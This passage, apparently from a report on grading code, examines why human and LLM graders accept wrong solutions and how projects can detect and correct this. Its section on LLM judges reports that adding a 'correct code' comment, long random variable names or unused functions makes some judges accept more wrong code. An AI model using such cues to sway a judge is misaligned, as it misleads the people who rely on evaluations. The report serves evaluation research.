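LMR-BENCH had six solutions per task. A test that all six passed would score 0, and one that three passed and three failed would score 1. Anyone grading several solutions to the same problem could use this rule to find informative tests with little effort. But tests chosen this way will not expose a fault that all the solutions share.

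When nobody can supply good tests, graders could be required to try to break each solution before accepting it. Kaufman and Murali describe a function that checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer than a given threshold, and an assertion for it that mistakenly ignores pairs of equal numbers. With the list [2, 2] and a threshold of 1, the function correctly returns true, but the assertion wrongly reports an error. A grader who had to try repeated values, empty lists and extreme sizes would find this fault even without suspecting it. If graders also had to give a failing input for each rejection, the requirement shouldn't produce many false rejections, except when a grader gets the expected output wrong.

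### Mixing in solutions with known answers

A project can hide solutions with trusted gold labels among the ordinary ones and record whether each grader accepts or rejects them. The hidden solutions must include both wrong and correct ones, because a grader who rejected everything would have a perfect record on the wrong ones. The rates at which graders accept wrong solutions and reject correct ones then help the project choose between changing the instructions and giving graders better tests.

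These items measure leniency but don't reduce it unless graders learn from their mistakes. They also take a lot of grader time, because a precise estimate needs many items. If a grader accepts 3 of 10 known-wrong solutions, the 95% confidence interval for the false acceptance rate runs from 11% to 60%. With 15 of 50, it runs from 19% to 44%. Fifty wrong and fifty correct items at ten minutes each would take nearly 17 hours per grader, while a single pass through all of LMR-BENCH took about 28 hours of grading in total. A small project can estimate an average rate across its graders, but not a precise rate for each one.

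The known answers may also be wrong. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* re-examined programs from widely used benchmarks. In one benchmark, the released tests defined their checks but never called them, so a faulty program could pass untested. After an audit with stronger tests, the researcher looked for counterexamples and found defects in 79 more programs. Before this correction, the language models under study seemed to reject roughly 10% of correct programs when asked only for a verdict. Afterwards, the figure was 3.7%. A project whose check items have wrong answers would penalise its best graders in the same way.

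How accurate graders appear also depends on where the wrong items come from. Faults that an earlier grader caught are easier than average, because the ones nobody noticed are missing from the set, so they tend to make graders look better than they are. Faults planted on purpose may be harder than average, which would tend to make graders look worse than they are. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used both kinds and found that the planted bugs were harder to catch and more severe.

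### CriticGPT and its successors

To train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that writes critiques of code, McAleese and colleagues, then at OpenAI, had contractors insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. The researchers also asked them to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.

In one example, ChatGPT wrote a function that makes a list of n empty lists. A contractor changed it to use `[[]] * n`, which looks equivalent and prints the same result. But the new version contains the same inner list n times, so adding an item to one adds it to all.

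The contractor then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Knowing where the bug was made it easy to see which critiques had found it. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to train the critic. When CriticGPT reviews code, a search procedure generates many candidate critiques and picks the one with the highest value of

reward score + length setting × number of problems highlighted

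A higher length setting favours critiques that list more problems, which find more real bugs but also invent more.

To compare the critics with people, McAleese and colleagues had contractors review code without help. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. They could run the code, consult manuals and decline a task. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both still caught substantially more of the planted bugs, though the paper shows the shares only in a bar chart, without exact percentages. McAleese and colleagues think the main reason is that the contractors wrote shorter reviews, followed by their lack of relevant knowledge, for example of particular Python libraries, and the difficulty of the bugs. The result doesn't give a false acceptance rate, because missing a bug in a written review isn't quite the same as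 accepting the code.

The critic also found errors in ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". Most of this data wasn't code. When the critic reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases decided that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

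These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem, whereas the 6% appears to cover "flawless" answers in general. If the critic had reported problems in a quarter of the answers, the 24% would amount to 6% of the whole set, no more than people found without it. The result does show that a critic can point people to answers worth rechecking.

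CriticGPT's main defect was inventing bugs and complaining about trivia much more often than people did. Contractors who edited its critiques made both kinds of comment less often than the critic alone, but more often than people working without help. Their reviews were more complete than those of unaided people but no more complete than the critic's own. They often deleted the critic's comments and less often added new ones. Similarly, in the earlier experiment, developers who started from an automated review found almost nothing beyond it.

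OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), reports that people helped by a critic model outperformed those without it 60% of the time. That figure is based on which critique another contractor preferred, not on whether the verdicts were correct. OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes mislabelled answers after seeing bugs the critic had invented, so critics can cause false rejections.

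McAleese and colleagues tested verdicts directly by giving contractors 20 minutes to pick the correct solution to a hard competition problem from a pair, without running the code. The critic did not help them significantly, and it could seldom find the faults itself. A critic should therefore help most with faults that it can find but people tend to overlook, and much less with code that is too hard for both.

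Critics have improved greatly since then. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, gave a GPT-5 reviewer access to the whole project and the ability to run code. It caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the proposed change. To decide which comments developers should see, they weigh the benefit of a true finding against the cost of checking it and the harm from a false alarm. If P is the chance that a comment is right, their formula implies showing it when

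P > (cost of checking + harm from a false alarm) / (benefit of a true finding + harm from a false alarm)

Suppose a true finding saves an hour, checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. A review comment is worth showing if its chance of being right is at least 21%. Trębacz and colleagues chose to miss somewhat more bugs so that developers would trust the comments that remained. A grading project may prefer to accept more false alarms and miss fewer bugs if a missed fault would turn into a wrong gold label. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that teams may treat a review without comments as proof that the code is safe, which is the omission error described earlier under automation bias.

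Current models are very accurate judges of short programs. With corrected labels, the six models in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* accepted only 1.0% of faulty programs when asked for a verdict alone. When the prompt also required an explanation and a fix, they accepted 0.8%, but false rejections rose from 3.7% to 5.9%. The fixes also give a human grader something concrete to check, and 93% of those proposed for faulty programs passed the tests. The models' error rates are far below those of the people in the experiments described earlier. However, the programs were short and had clear requirements, so the results may not carry over to code that implements a method from a research paper, where a critic may misread the paper just as the author of the code did.

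### What can make an LLM judge lenient

A project that relies on a critic or LLM judge also takes on its biases. In *Don’t Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) edited correct and wrong solutions to beginners' competition problems without changing what the code did. The LLM judges, mostly models from 2024, had no reference solution or test results.

Of the changes tested, adding the comment "correct code" did the most to make the model judges accept code. On Python programs, it raised the share of wrong solutions that GPT-4o accepted from 37% to 49%. Replacing variable names with 24 random letters also tended to make the judges more lenient. Moon and colleagues studied Gemini 2.0 Flash in more detail and found that this effect grew with the length of the names, although single-letter names made the model stricter. Human readers would probably find long random names harder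 to follow.

Adding one function that the program never used had no consistent effect across models and languages. Adding several made Gemini clearly more lenient:

| Gemini 2.0 Flash on Python programs | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 79.7% | 36.5% | 1.18 | −0.24 |
| Six unused functions added | 88.2% | 55.1% | 1.06 | −0.66 |
| Unchanged, with a prompt to write test cases first | 63.8% | 30.3% | 0.87 | 0.08 |

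The unused functions mainly lowered the model's threshold for accepting code, since it accepted more correct solutions as well as more wrong ones. Asking the model for test cases made it stricter but worse at telling correct code from wrong code, and false rejections rose from 20% to 36%. Because this changed only the prompt and the model had to reason about its tests without running them, the experiment provides little evidence about the value of tests that are run.

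Newer models may be less susceptible. An easy precaution is to remove comments and unused functions before a judge sees the code, and to check whether its verdict changes when variables are renamed. Removing comments could help people too, since poor explanations misled participants in Kaufman and Murali's assertion study.

### Time, expertise, payment and "cannot tell"

More time should help graders who are still finding faults when they have to stop. But the CriticGPT contractors missed many planted bugs despite having about 50 minutes, so more time is not enough if graders don't know what to look for. Kaufman and Murali limited their main experiment to ten assertions because participants in a pilot began to lose attention after that many. Giving each grader fewer solutions may therefore be better than allowing more time for a long batch. Grouping similar solutions, as discussed earlier,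 may save time but hasn't made real graders more accurate.

Graders' expertise has to match the task. Someone with years of Python experience may not know the library or research method a solution depends on. Project managers can ask graders about this before assigning work, which takes little effort if there are enough graders to choose from. Experts may still be too strict with methods they dislike, as some of the mathematics teachers were.

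Payment can change the criterion, as the earlier formula for β implies. If right rejections pay twice as much as right acceptances and wrong verdicts pay nothing, a grader who wants to maximize earnings will accept only solutions that are at least 67% likely to be correct, and so will also reject more correct solutions. Paying extra only for faults that the grader demonstrates with a failing input gives the grader a reason to keep searching, without rewarding rejections made without checking.

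There is little evidence on whether paying graders to be skeptical works. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) describes a study that encouraged and paid participants to distrust the AI, but it did so to control over-reliance, not to measure the effect of payment. The small bonus in Beck and colleagues' emissions experiment had no clear effect. In that experiment, having to supply a correction made people reject less often, whereas the language models above rejected more correct programs when they had to give an explanation and a fix. A project that demands evidence for rejections should therefore also ask people for evidence when they accept, such as a list of the inputs they tried.

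Letting graders answer "cannot tell" means they don't have to guess, but it helps only if the project sends those solutions to someone better informed. Counting them as passes would bring the leniency back, and counting them as failures would add false rejections. Graders may also rarely use the option. The CriticGPT contractors declined only 4% of tasks, mostly because the text wasn't in English or the task was broken, not because they felt they lacked the expertise. Check items can show whether graders say "cannot tell" when they should.

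Few of these measures have good evidence from people grading code:

| Measure | Evidence from people | Risk of false rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Separate questions or a specific rubric | None on code; rubrics helped LLM graders | Higher if graders apply each item too literally |
| Supplied tests | Large gain among 15 programmers | High when someone misjudges a test |
| Duty to try to break the code | Plausible only | Low if a rejection needs a failing input |
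| Check items with known answers | Measure errors; no evidence that they reduce them | None, unless a bad label teaches graders the wrong lesson |
| AI critic | More complete reviews, but no significant help on hard problems | Higher when the critic invents faults |
| More time | Fewer wrong acceptances in the emissions experiment, without random assignment | Higher in the same experiment |
| Relevant expertise | Mixed | Higher for methods the expert dislikes |
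| Payment for faults | Plausible only | Higher unless graders must demonstrate the fault |
| "Cannot tell" | Less guessing in a memory experiment | Low if someone else then decides |

### One solution, graded step by step

Take the task of finding the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. An invented wrong solution walks along the list and returns the first number skipped between two neighbours, or the last number plus 1 if there is no gap. A grader could proceed as follows:

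1. Read the task before the solution and write down the standard: "Return the smallest whole number, from 0 upwards, that is not in the list. An empty list gives 0."
2. Write down some inputs and their right outputs before running anything. An ordinary case is [0, 1, 3], which should give 2. Cases that might break a solution are an empty list, a list with no gap and one that doesn't start at 0, such as [1, 2, 4, 6], which should give 0.
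3. Remove the model's comments and explanation, read the code and run the inputs. The solution passes the ordinary case but returns 3 for [1, 2, 4, 6].
4. Check the expected output against the written standard, since half the programmers in one group got this very case wrong. Zero is missing from the list, so the test is right and the code is wrong.
5. Answer the three questions separately. The output is wrong, and the code ignores the instruction to count from 0. Whether the idea is sound is arguable, but that doesn't affect the pass rate. Record a rejection with [1, 2, 4, 6] as the evidence.
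6. If every input had passed, look at an AI critic's comments next, and reject only for a fault that a failing input or the written standard confirms. Accept if the inputs cover the standard and no fault has turned up. Otherwise answer "cannot tell" and pass the solution on with a list of the inputs tried.

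## Combining verdicts and correcting for known error

A project that can't prevent its graders' mistakes can still collect several verdicts on each solution and combine them. How much this helps depends on the rule for combining verdicts and on whether the graders make the same mistakes.

### What voting can do

Suppose three graders mark every solution, and each resembles grader A from the first section, who accepted 40% of wrong solutions and rejected 10% of correct ones. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that one grader's mistake on a solution doesn't make another's more likely. The chance that at least two of the three accept a wrong solution is then

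3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352

and the chance that all three do is 0.4³, or 0.064.

Now suppose instead that 30% of the wrong solutions are plausible enough to fool everyone, and that each grader accepts one in seven of the rest. A single grader's false acceptance rate is still 40%, but voting works much less well:

| Rule for accepting | Wrong solutions accepted, independent errors | Wrong solutions accepted, 30% fool everyone | Correct solutions rejected |
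|---|---|---|---|
| One grader | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| Majority of three | 35% | 34% | 3% |
| All of three | 6% | 30% | 27% |
| Majority of five | 32% | 32% | 1% |
| All of five | 1% | 30% | 41% |

Majority voting mainly reduces false rejections, because those are already rare for each grader. If 40 of 100 solutions are correct, a single grader and a majority of three graders with independent errors both report a 60% success rate. Requiring all three graders to accept a solution greatly reduces false acceptances if their errors are independent. If the graders tend to accept the same wrong solutions, this rule still rejects 27% of correct solutions but removes few false acceptances.

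A majority vote is more likely than a single grader to accept a wrong solution that fools more than half of graders. In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, 90% of programmers accepted the incorrect assertion about shared list elements. A majority of three such programmers would accept it 97% of the time.

One way to describe shared error is to ask how many independent votes a panel is worth. If k graders' errors have an average correlation of r, then

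effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

In the example where 30% of wrong solutions fool every grader, r for wrong solutions is about 0.64, so three graders are equivalent to 1.3 independent ones. Even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 1.6.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine language models from seven families. The models judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, with the majority view of 100 people taken as the correct answer. The nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The panel never clearly outperformed its best member.

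A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online shops, 21 judge configurations were worth about 2.6 votes, but the panel outperformed each individual judge. Human graders of code may share more or fewer errors than these models do.

### Adjudication, and why agreement needs checking too

In adjudication, a better-informed reviewer settles doubtful or disputed verdicts. If a perfect adjudicator decided every case on which the three graders split, the only wrong solutions accepted would be those that all three graders had accepted. These make up 6% of wrong solutions if the graders' errors are independent and 30% if the errors are shared in the way described above.

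The adjudicator would review about 54 of the 100 solutions in the independent case, but only about 26 in the shared case. Shared leniency therefore reduces disputes, and a project manager who uses disputes as a warning sign would think grading was going well.

To find this problem, the adjudicator has to recheck a random sample of the unanimous acceptances. In the shared case, about 18 of the 47 unanimously accepted solutions are wrong, so a thorough check of 20 should find seven or eight wrong solutions. With independent errors, it should find two or three. Finding none in a sample of 20 is only modest reassurance, since up to about 14% of the unanimous acceptances could still be wrong.

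The adjudicator needs something the graders lacked, such as stronger tests, more time, or an explanation from the person who wrote the original code. A senior colleague who only rereads the solution may be fooled by the same plausible line. It also helps if the adjudicator reaches a view before seeing the votes and records the failing input or requirement that settled the case, so others can check the decision.

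### SWE-bench Verified: three annotators and a veto

The history of SWE-bench Verified shows how many flaws can get past several careful annotators. They judged benchmark tasks, not solutions, but the same arithmetic applies if a false acceptance means keeping a flawed task in the benchmark.

In OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 developers with Python experience screened 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench. To qualify, they had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled carefully. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on two possible problems: a description too vague to be fair, and unit tests that would reject valid solutions. OpenAI kept the most severe of the three ratings and removed any task with a 2 or 3. Under this unanimity rule (see the table above), one objection was enough to remove a task. The rule removed 68.3% of the tasks,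 and OpenAI acknowledged that some of them were probably sound.

People had good reason to trust the 500 tasks in the final benchmark. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (June 2025), Brand and Denain estimated that only 5–10% were flawed. They cited the use of three annotators and project maintainers' having merged every reference patch. They examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved, and judged 14 invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 gave an error rate of about 6% for the whole benchmark. Applying the same rate to tasks that only one or two systems had solved as well raised the estimate to 10%.

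OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) gives a much worse estimate. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and another team checked every problem they raised. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. In 18.8%, they checked for features that the description didn't mention, and the other 5.1% had various problems.

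One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description. A model that solves the problem but gives the function a different name fails before the tests run.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI chose because a strong model kept failing them. *SWE-Cycle* (Guan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) misquotes it as the share of the whole benchmark. The 59.4% is 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500 if all the others are sound, which is still well above Brand and Denain's range.

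This doesn't prove that the 2024 annotators shared a blind spot. About 540 tasks survived the screening, and if 16% of those were flawed, about 88 flawed tasks got through. If all of the roughly 1,160 removed tasks were also flawed, three annotators together missed about 7% of the flawed tasks, the same share that independent annotators would miss together if each missed 41%. If some of the removed tasks were sound, the miss rate was higher. The veto left many flawed tasks in the benchmark partly because the original pool contained so many.

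The 2026 reviewers also started from better evidence. When a strong model repeatedly fails a task, the task itself may be faulty, and no model in 2024 was good enough to provide that evidence. But choosing tasks this way mainly finds tests that reject correct solutions. If a test accepts wrong solutions, models pass it and the task never comes up for review. METR's maintainers rejected many patches that had passed the tests, even after an adjustment based on human-written patches, which suggests that this problem is substantial too.

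### Before or after seeing the machine's verdict

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, then audited that benchmark too in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken, and these went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents with access to each task's code and tests investigated it several times, and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken tasks. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and together identified 249 as broken.

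The engineers formed their own opinion from the description, the tests and the reference solution before they looked at the machine analysis. They then gave each task a label and a severity rating based on specific evidence, and sent disagreements and low-confidence cases for further review. Because they formed their opinion first, the gap between 249 and 200 is informative. The gap was largest for tests that check too little and so can let incomplete solutions pass. Engineers chose this as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agent review. The engineers seem to have been better at noticing where false acceptances could occur.

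Nobody reviewed a sample of the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the audit can't show how many broken tasks the filter missed. The engineers may also have guessed that every task they saw was suspected of being broken. "Not broken" wasn't the most common label for any of the 286 tasks, which could mean that the filter was very accurate or that the engineers expected to find problems.

OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and no longer recommends it. The best model had passed 80.3% of the tasks. If only 70% are sound, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, perhaps with incomplete solutions.

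Guan and colleagues instead used human annotators to check an automated grader. The grader, an AI agent called SWE-Judge, scores submissions to their 489-task benchmark by reading the code and running tests. The researchers took 371 cases in which its verdict differed from that of a conventional test script and asked annotators which was right. The annotators chose SWE-Judge's verdict in 366 cases, the script's in 2 and neither in 3.

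Before deciding, the annotators read SWE-Judge's scores and reasons, along with an analysis by another language model. From the script they had only a pass or fail and a log, so an unsure annotator had a fluent argument only for SWE-Judge's verdict. SWE-Judge may well have been right nearly every time, since scripts often break for trivial reasons. But the 98.6% measures how often people endorsed its verdict after reading the argument for it, which is likely higher than how often they would have reached the same verdict alone.

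The paper describes the human scores for the benchmark's longest tasks as independent. They matched SWE-Judge's scores exactly on 99.1% of 2,903 ratings, each from 0 to 2. People rarely agree that closely with one another, even on simpler questions. Le and colleagues' developers, for example, were unanimous on only 62% of patches. The annotators also had to mark where SWE-Judge had scored too high or too low, so they must have seen its scores. The paper doesn't say whether they had decided on their own scores first.

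The study's annotators checked 86 verdicts on which SWE-Judge and the script agreed and confirmed 85, which puts the error rate among such verdicts below about 6%. A second researcher rechecked 48 annotations blind and found one mistake. Hiding SWE-Judge's reasoning from a random half of the annotators would have shown how much it influenced them.

### Correcting the success rate

If a project knows how often a grader makes each kind of mistake, it can estimate the true success rate without knowing which verdicts are wrong. Let θ be the share of solutions that are correct. The share that the grader accepts is then

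observed = θ × H + (1 − θ) × F

and solving for θ gives

θ = (observed − F) / (H − F)

Grader A accepted 60% of solutions, with an H of 0.90 and an F of 0.40. The formula gives (0.60 − 0.40) / (0.90 − 0.40), or 40%, which is the true rate. Grader B's 44% also becomes 40%. Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after Rogan and Gladen's 1978 paper on screening tests for disease. Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend it for scores from LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), but it works the same way for people.

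Lee and colleagues also show that an uncorrected score is too high if the model's true success rate is below F / (F + 1 − H) and too low if it is above. For grader A, this threshold is 80%, so A would overrate most models but underrate a very good one.

The correction makes the estimate less precise, because dividing by H − F magnifies every error in the other numbers. Suppose A marks 100 solutions, and the project has estimated A's error rates from 50 correct and 50 wrong check items. Lee and colleagues' formula then gives a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 65% for the corrected rate. With 500 solutions and 200 check items of each kind, the interval narrows to 27% to 52%. Wrong check items are more useful here than correct ones, because they contribute most of the uncertainty.

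If H is close to F, the grader is hardly better than chance and the formula is useless. The formula can also give impossible results. If A accepted only 35 of 100 solutions, the corrected success rate would be −10%, which Lee and colleagues would report as 0.

The formula assumes constant error rates, which is its most serious problem for unfamiliar code. It still works if a new model gets more or fewer solutions right, but not if the model's wrong solutions are harder to spot than the wrong ones among the check items. Suppose a grader's F is 0.40 on familiar approaches and 0.60 on unfamiliar ones, H is 0.90 on both, and the project has measured F only on familiar solutions.

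| | Model X, familiar approaches | Model Y, unfamiliar approaches |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 40% |
| Solutions accepted | 65% | 72% |
| Corrected with F = 0.40 | 50% | 64% |

Y is really 10 points worse than X. The raw verdicts make it look 7 points better, and the correction doubles that to 14.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case of this. An LLM judge marked two small models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded any advantage for Gemma. The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers (H − F = 0.09) than Qwen's (H − F = 0.38).

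Estimating error rates separately for each model removed the false certainty but left an interval too wide to be useful. Fiedler had more success with PPI++, which starts from the share of correct answers in a hand-checked sample of the model's own work and uses the judge's other verdicts only to refine that figure. This put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points instead of 5. When a grader is this unreliable, a formula can't replace carefully checking more solutions.

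The correction's main assumption is that error rates are constant, which some of its users acknowledge. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimated a model's error rates from 164 pairs of review comments, applied them to 65,704 pairs, and lists this assumption among its limitations. Researchers who suspect that graders are lenient towards unfamiliar code should measure F separately for such code, using check items from the models they are comparing.

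### Estimating error rates without gold labels

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates when nobody knows the true answers. They wrote about patients' records, but the method also applies when several graders mark the same solutions.

It begins with a provisional answer for each solution, such as the majority verdict. From these answers it estimates every grader's H and F, and the overall share of correct solutions, π. It then uses those rates to recalculate the chance that each solution is correct:

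chance correct = π × a / (π × a + (1 − π) × b)

Here a is the probability of the graders' verdicts if the solution is correct, and b is their probability if it is wrong. a is the product of H for each grader who accepted and 1 − H for each who rejected, and b is the same product with F in place of H. The new chances give new estimates of the error rates, and the two steps repeat until the numbers stop changing.

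Suppose two graders like A accept a solution and one like B rejects it. A majority vote would pass it, but with π at 0.4, the formula gives a 49% chance that it is correct, because A's acceptances are weak evidence and B is harder to fool.

The method assumes that graders' errors are independent once the true answer is known. If all the graders accept the same 30% of wrong solutions, their verdicts can't distinguish those solutions from correct ones. With plenty of data from the three graders in the earlier example, the method would estimate that about 57% of solutions are correct and that each grader's false acceptance rate is about 15%. Both figures are actually 40%, so the estimates would make the graders seem fairly strict when they aren't.

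In Kohli's study, this method and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. *AGORA* (2026) points out that the assumption of a few distinct classes also fails when quality varies continuously, as it might for readability or partly correct code.

An extension called GLAD, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes, allows some items to be harder than others:

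chance of a right verdict = 1 / (1 + exp(−ability × easiness))

If ability and easiness are both positive, the modeled probability of a correct verdict never falls below 50%. The model can therefore represent code that leaves competent graders guessing, but it can represent code that fools most of them only if easiness is allowed to be negative.

The many-facet Rasch model, which researchers use in educational testing, separates the severity of graders from the quality of the work. In its simplest form for accept-or-reject verdicts,

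log(chance of acceptance / chance of rejection) = quality of the solution − severity of the grader

Versions for larger studies add terms, such as one for task difficulty. The simple form fits graders A and B fairly well. The odds of acceptance are 2.6 times higher with A than with B for correct solutions and 2.4 times higher for wrong ones, so a single difference in severity describes both. The model can then adjust for whether a solution happened to get a harsh or a generous grader, even if no grader has marked everything, as long as enough solutions have more than one grader to link the graders to each other.

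However, severity in this model is only relative. Adding the same amount to every grader's severity and every solution's quality changes none of the predictions, so the model can't be used to detect that all the graders are too lenient. A project can anchor the scale by including check items with known answers.

The simple model also assumes that a grader is equally severe on all kinds of code. It might rate a grader who is strict on familiar solutions and generous on unfamiliar ones as average. Estimating a separate severity for each kind of code solves this but requires many more verdicts per grader.

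### Testing an LLM judge against human labels

Many projects combine several human ratings into one label and then measure how well an LLM judge agrees with it. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (November 2026) shows that this can hide disagreement among the raters. Six people rated commit messages, the short notes that describe a change to a program. On one criterion, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.69 overall but 0.40 on the half of the messages that divided them most.

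On those contested messages, GPT-4's agreement with the combined human label was 0.63, higher than the agreement between individual people. This comparison was unfair to people because combining six ratings averages out individual quirks. When the researchers compared each person with the combined rating of the other five, human agreement rose to 0.57 and GPT-4's lead was no longer statistically significant.

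Another apparent lead came from how the researchers selected contested items. On summaries of code that had divided the human raters, GPT-4-turbo beat the human baseline by 0.43. The researchers then replaced GPT-4-turbo with a person and selected summaries on which the other two raters disagreed. That person beat the baseline by a similar margin, 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python. Selecting items on which certain raters disagree makes those raters look unreliable, so almost any other rater looks better by comparison.

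The ratings in this study are partly matters of taste, and the study didn't test labels that are consistently wrong in one direction. Such labels can make an accurate judge look worse than a lenient one. If grader A's verdicts on 100 solutions were the gold labels for testing a judge that never makes a mistake, the judge would agree with A on only 72. It would appear to wrongly reject 40% of the correct solutions, because 24 of the 60 that A accepted are wrong. Grader C from the first section, who is as lenient as A, agrees with A on 90. A developer who chose a judge, or adjusted its prompt, to improve agreement with A would therefore favor one that graded like C.

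Looking only at items on which all human graders agree doesn't solve this, because those items include the wrong solutions that fooled everyone.

The correction formula fails in the same way. Lee and colleagues state that they treat human evaluation as the truth. Measured against A's labels, the perfect judge has an H of 36/60, or 0.6, and an F of 4/40, or 0.1. It accepts 40% of the solutions, which is the correct rate, but the formula changes this to (0.4 − 0.1) / (0.6 − 0.1), or 60%.
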